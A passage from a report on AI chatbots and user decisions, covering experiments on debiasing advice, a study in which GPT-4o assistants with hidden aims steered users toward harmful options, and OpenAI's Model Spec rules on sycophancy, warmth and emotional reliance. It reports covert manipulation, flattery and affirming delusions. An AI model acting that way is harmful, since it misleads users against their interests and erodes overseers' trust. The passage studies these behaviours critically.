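| Anchoring (births per day) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy (points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

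Compulsory advice clearly reduced the first three biases. Advice on request clearly reduced only anchoring, perhaps because many people didn't ask for it. Reflective questions didn't clearly reduce any of the four biases, but they made people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent.

The anchoring result shows why direct answers worked better than questions. About 9,900 babies are born in the US each day. Without AI, the median guess was about 600 among people who had seen the low number and about 24,000 among those who had seen the high one. With compulsory advice, both medians were close to the true figure. Pip had probably just told people the answer rather than taught them to resist anchoring.

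Pip made the decoy effect worse. BIT's own tests suggest that without the decoy, Pip warned people that the expensive bundle was distorting their judgement, which pushed them towards the cheap subscription. With the decoy, Pip could identify the trick but still recommended the bundle. Making the advice compulsory seems to have strengthened its influence, whether the advice was good or bad.

The benefits also didn't last after people stopped using the AI. When participants later faced new sunk cost and decoy scenarios without Pip, those who had used it were no less biased than the others.

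Dropout makes all these results less certain. The share of participants who finished was 94% without AI, 83% with advice on request, 70% with compulsory advice and 65% with reflective advice. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. BIT calculated that in the worst case, where the people who dropped out would have given the most extreme answers, some of the results could shrink substantially or even reverse. A company that forced users to consult a chatbot could also expect to lose some of them.

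### Covert steering

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate steering by AI on 233 people. Each participant considered three invented situations about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker, for example, was cheap at first, but its subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

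Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated the options again. One version of the assistant had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

With either manipulative assistant, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial cases, compared with roughly 30% with the neutral one. (The paper gives the neutral figure as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results.) In emotional cases, the shares were about 42% and 13%. Giving the assistant a list of tactics made little difference, so a hidden aim alone was enough to make a general chatbot manipulative.

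At least three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant still found it helpful. Some noticed signs of an ulterior motive, mostly in the financial cases, though nobody asked them about this directly. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore miss the manipulation, much as OpenAI missed ChatGPT's flattery in its A/B tests.

The choices were hypothetical, and the products had no brand names to look up. In real life, someone might check a tracker's reviews before buying it. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be easier to manipulate.

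### Does the intention matter to the user?

Readers who see only the text can't respond directly to the intention behind it. If a summary leaves out a hotel's broken lift, a wheelchair user may book the wrong room whether the omission was a mistake or the owner paid for it. The accidental slant in the San Diego experiment shifted choices by about 32 points, and the manipulative assistants increased harmful switches by roughly 30. The two studies measured different things, and the San Diego team chose extreme examples, but accidental slant can have large effects.

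Sabour and colleagues' trial can't show whether a hidden aim has an effect beyond the bad advice it produces, because the neutral assistant usually gave different advice. A better test would add an assistant that has no hidden aim but recommends the harmful option by mistake. If people followed it as often as they followed the manipulative one, the advice itself would be the main cause of their harmful choices.

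Intention could still affect how much harm a system does overall. GPT-3.5-turbo accidentally made about as many reviews more positive as more negative, so the effects on sales might largely cancel out. A shop that wanted to sell more would slant every summary in the same direction. An assistant with a hidden aim can also respond to a user's doubts over ten turns, which a fixed summary can't do.

The remedies differ too. A developer can look for accidental slant by comparing summaries with their sources and has little reason to hide what it finds, while a company that profits from a slant has a reason not to look. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a slant is accidental, as with the TripAdvisor summaries.

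Quan and Shen argue that slanted summaries could count as deceptive under the US Federal Trade Commission's standard, which covers practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Because the standard concerns the effect on consumers, a regulator may be able to act without proving that anyone meant to mislead them.

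## How OpenAI wrote, trained and tested its rules for tone

In October 2025 the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, contained detailed rules on warmth, flattery, certainty and emotional reliance, which is dependence on an AI system for support or company at the expense of other people or activities. That month OpenAI also reported that an update to ChatGPT had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. These figures measure the replies, not their effect on the people who read them. A year later the company retired most of its detailed style rules and reorganised the document around five general values.

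### Who could override the rules

In the 27 October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) gave each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule. A user-level rule applies by default, but a user or developer (a business or programmer who builds a product on OpenAI's models) can override it with an explicit instruction. A guideline is weaker and can give way to a hint, such as the user's writing style.

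| Rule | Level | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Support the user's ties with other people | Root | Nothing |
| Don't be sycophantic | User | An explicit instruction |
| Don't lie | User | An explicit instruction |
| Answer a goodbye with a goodbye | User | An explicit instruction |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | An explicit instruction or a hint |
| Be warm | Guideline | An explicit instruction or a hint |

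The root rule on real-world ties forbids any relationship with a user that undermines their capacity or desire for relationships with other people. It also forbids the model to start flirting or to escalate emotional closeness. In one of OpenAI's examples of a violation, a user mentions feeling lonely and the model replies that it wishes it could hold them.

On a plain reading of these levels, a company could use OpenAI's models for a very affectionate companion, but not for one that turns users against their friends. It could also instruct the model to praise every business plan, because the rule against sycophancy is only a default. The teaser that kept people chatting after they said goodbye in the companion app experiments ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") would also break OpenAI's default, but a developer could explicitly ask for it, at least until it started to damage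 the user's other relationships.

OpenAI holds its own consumer products to a stricter standard: customisation and personalisation should never override any rule ranked above a guideline. ChatGPT's personality settings may therefore change how warm it is, but not how readily it agrees. The company's sample replies about an unanswered message, described in the first section, suggest that it is hard in practice to change one without the other.

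### Separating warmth from approval

Under the warmth guideline, the model should show "frank, genuine friendliness" without being saccharine or full of therapy speak. By default it should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. The Oxford researchers gave nearly the opposite instruction when they had replies rewritten in the voice of someone's closest friend.

Under the sycophancy rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. When people ask for an opinion of their work, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" and not a "sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI illustrates this with a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. Both of its sample replies are friendly and admire the poem's details. The acceptable one also suggests an improvement and points out that the poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern.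 The other breaks the rule because it does neither.

Two more examples show when it is safe to match a user's tone. When a user announces in capitals and exclamation marks that they are going to be a lawyer, OpenAI wants an equally excited reply. Another user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". An excited reply to this user would break OpenAI's rules, because the user shows signs of mania and the excitement would encourage an impulsive decision. The line in ChatGPT's April 2025 prompt about matching the user's vibe did not distinguish between these cases.

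In most of these cases OpenAI objects to the content of a friendly reply, because of something it endorses or omits. But some of the rules are only about manner. One sample reply correctly explains how two apps agree on an encryption key and seems unlikely to harm anyone, but OpenAI marks it as a violation because the tone is dry.

The examples aren't entirely consistent either. The model shouldn't pretend to have feelings, yet when a user calls it their favourite AI, the approved reply includes the words "it means a lot". One such remark is harmless, but in the month-long trial of friendlier and colder models, people who talked to the friendlier versions became slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, which is some reason to be careful with such remarks.

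### How certain to sound

OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes by correctness and confidence, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The model should express doubt when its doubt would or should affect what the user does, and should do so more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences.

The ranking isn't enough to decide when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Here are some invented scores for two questions, one about a film's release date and one about a drug dose.

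| Outcome | Film | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4 | 4 |
| Hedged and right | 3 | 3 |
| No answer | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged and wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | −4 |

If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a hedged answer scores 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average. A confident answer scores 4p for the film's release date and 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4 for the drug's dose. If the model is 70% sure, a hedged answer scores 2.4 in both cases, while a confident one scores 2.8 for the release date and 1.6 for the dose. So the model should give the release date plainly and hedge the dose. It should hedge the dose whenever it is between 50% and 83% sure, and decline to answer below 50%. Hedging is never the best choice for the release date.

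This is the selective hedging discussed earlier, which also depends on how well the model can estimate its own accuracy. OpenAI asked, too, for everyday phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages unless the user asks for a number, which makes replies more natural but less precise.

Expressing uncertainty was only a guideline, which is a little odd, since an impatient user could in theory switch it off without meaning to. The stronger rule against lying gives some protection, because it also requires the model to clarify uncertainty where needed.

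### Turning the rules into training

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI published it on the same day as the revised Model Spec, more than three weeks after the update. The company said the spec's new wording on real-world relationships and delusions made longstanding goals more explicit.

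For each area, staff wrote a detailed guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy, that describes the features of such conversations and of good and bad replies. Mental health and safety experts outside the company reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the guides to train and grade the model.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies or advised on the general approach, and others analysed or rated the models' replies.

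In an example from OpenAI of the behaviour it trained for, a user tells ChatGPT that they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and mentions that real people can surprise and challenge them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply encourages human contact, but its closing question invites the user to keep talking to the chatbot. A therapist might ask the same question for good reasons. Only a study of users could show whether it helps them or mainly prolongs the chat.

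### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI evaluated the update by estimating how often replies in real use fell short of the guides, running automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and having clinicians compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

| Area | Fall in unsatisfactory replies, real use | Automated score, before and after | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians |
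|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The headline range of 65% to 80% comes from the first column of figures. These percentages are relative reductions, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the absolute change is unknown.

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the automated scores make ChatGPT look worse than it is in everyday use and can't show how common the problem is. A score of 50% on emotional reliance, for example, doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's replies to attached users were bad. A test with room for improvement is more useful to a developer than one that every model passes.

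Clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did. On emotional reliance, the share of replies that failed fell by 94% in the automated tests, from 50% to 3%, and by 42% in the clinicians' assessments. The reductions were 89% and 39% for psychosis and mania, and 61% and 52% for suicide and self-harm, the area where clinicians found the most improvement and the automated tests found the least.

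Different baselines may explain part of this. The automated tests compared the new model with the previous GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The two evaluations may also have used different conversations. More worryingly, OpenAI trained the model with the same guides it used for grading, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides more than it learned to satisfy clinicians.

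### How far the clinicians agreed

Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. That is better than chance, but chance alone could produce much of this agreement. For example, two clinicians who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

Some disagreement among experts about the best reply is inevitable, and OpenAI acknowledges that it happens. One psychiatrist may want a firm statement that no aircraft can insert thoughts into anybody's head, while another may worry that contradicting a frightened person will end the conversation. A score of 97% means that 97% of replies fit OpenAI's guide, according to OpenAI's automated grader. It can't mean that the model gives the answer clinicians want 97% of the time, because clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of replies.

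The clinicians who graded the replies were part of the same group that helped write ideal replies and shape the approach, though OpenAI calls them independent. OpenAI also doesn't say in its announcement whether they knew which model had produced each reply. A stronger test would use clinicians with no part in the project and hide the models' identities from them.

### Why rare cases are hard to count

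OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These conversations are hard to detect automatically, and OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease. Suppose a detector finds 90% of attached users and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Among a million users, 1,500 of them attached, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, so about 88% of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates in the announcement, but it warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results and that its estimates may change.

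If many of the flagged conversations were ordinary, some of the apparent improvement in the 80% figure could come from a change in how ChatGPT talks to people who were never at risk.

### From better replies to better outcomes

None of the three measures tracks what happens to users after they read a reply. Suppose a person tells ChatGPT that they prefer it to people, and its reply fits the guide perfectly. That reply would count as a success whether the person called a friend, agreed with it but still spent the evening chatting with ChatGPT, or felt rejected and moved to a companion app with fewer safeguards.

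Emotional reliance also develops over weeks or months, so a test that grades replies measures it poorly. In their trial, OpenAI and MIT at least asked people about their loneliness and dependence. A similar trial could randomly assign volunteers to the August or October version of ChatGPT for a month, then compare their use, sleep and time with other people. It would have to exclude anyone in crisis, because OpenAI couldn't ethically withhold the safer version from them.

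The update still seems worthwhile. Researchers don't need a month-long trial to know that some kinds of reply should be less common, such as telling a frightened person that newscasters really are reading their mind, which OpenAI lists as a violation in the Model Spec. The case is weaker for emotional reliance, because nobody has shown which replies make people less dependent.

Long conversations are another concern, because there is evidence that models can return to affirming a delusion a few turns after a correction. OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. It has since described tests that simulate long mental health conversations and updates that help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard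 testing for new models.

The October 2025 scores don't cover ordinary flattery, such as telling someone who wants reassurance, but isn't in a mental health emergency, that they were right to shout at their sister. A model could do this and still score 97% on emotional reliance. In independent tests by Cheng and colleagues, which predate the October update, GPT-5 rarely disapproved of what people had done when they asked for advice.

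### Five values in place of style rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

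OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer, while some stronger defaults remain, including approaching questions objectively. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but it shouldn't assume they want this just because it expects them to enjoy the answer. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

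This division makes sense if style is a matter of taste, while agreement affects the substance of an answer. People like different tones, and a rule that treats a dry explanation of encryption as a fault imposes one company's taste on everyone.

People's preferences aren't a safe guide to style either. In the month-long trial, the degree of friendliness that people liked most was also about the degree that made them most attached. A model that adapts its style to each user could reach that level of friendliness without saying anything false or flattering.

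To help models adapt to people, the new version also includes guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what somebody wants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user made models more likely to agree with the user when they shouldn't. The new default on objectivity is meant to prevent this, and its success will depend on whether training can teach models to let memories affect their tone but not their factual claims.

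The revised document addresses the problem behind the April 2025 update. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model can mention that risk and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't decide for them. That kind of reply might have helped Cheng and colleagues' participants, since agreement made them less willing to repair their relationships.

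### The case for keeping specific rules

OpenAI itself made a good argument for detailed rules a year earlier, in the 2025 version. It accepted that a model could in theory work out the right style from general principles, but argued that doing so for every reply is impractical and makes behaviour less predictable. Specific rules also show a model how to balance principles that conflict. More capable models may have weakened the argument about impracticality, but values such as care and human agency still conflict, and people still want to know what to expect.

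Specific rules are also easier for outsiders to check. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework for AI that more people can understand and help shape. Anyone can send a model 200 goodbyes and see whether it says goodbye back, much as researchers did with companion apps. Testing whether a model acts with care is much harder, because the tester first has to decide what care requires.

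Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, objects that some of the retired guidance wasn't about style. The older document had sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and Mowshowitz would have given them more authority instead of removing them. He also thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. But overall he considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

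His point about labels also applies to more mundane rules. In the 2025 version, the rules on goodbyes and on sounding like a colleague were in a chapter called "Use appropriate style", though both could affect how long people stay and how attached they become. When a company retires style guidance, it needs to check each rule for effects like these, because it can't tell from the chapter heading which rules matter for safety.

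The best counterargument is that a written rule against sycophancy didn't prevent the April 2025 failure. What a company rewards and measures may matter more than whether it writes fifty rules or five values. OpenAI could test this by training two copies of a model, one on each version of the document, and comparing how they respond in the same conversations. It has promised to share results from its new methods for teaching the values, and concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

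Other developers face the same choice. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that there is little independent guidance on writing model specs, and identifies eight open problems.

### Anthropic's split between character and small rules

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the 2026 revision widened the difference. OpenAI has moved from detailed rules to general values, but those values are still mostly instructions about what to do.

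Anthropic gives more specific instructions on tone in Claude's system prompts. The July 2026 prompt described in the first section includes an instruction not to ask departing users to stay, which closely resembles OpenAI's 2025 rule on goodbyes.

Some of Anthropic's instructions are narrower than anything in OpenAI's document. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked prompts for two successive versions of one model. Both forbid bullet points when Claude declines a task, because the extra care "helps soften the blow". One also rules out formatting in friendly or emotional chats, where it might seem too formal. Anthropic is treating layout as part of tone, which is plausible, but the leaked prompts include no evidence that people take a refusal better in paragraphs.

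Breunig sees the changes between versions as a sign that models' quirks and the products built on them keep shifting, so prompts have to change too. That is a practical reason to keep small style rules in a prompt, which a company can rewrite quickly, and lasting principles in a document it uses for training. But a prompt applies only where the company installs it. A business that builds its own app on the same model writes its own prompt, so its users get the manner the model learned in training.
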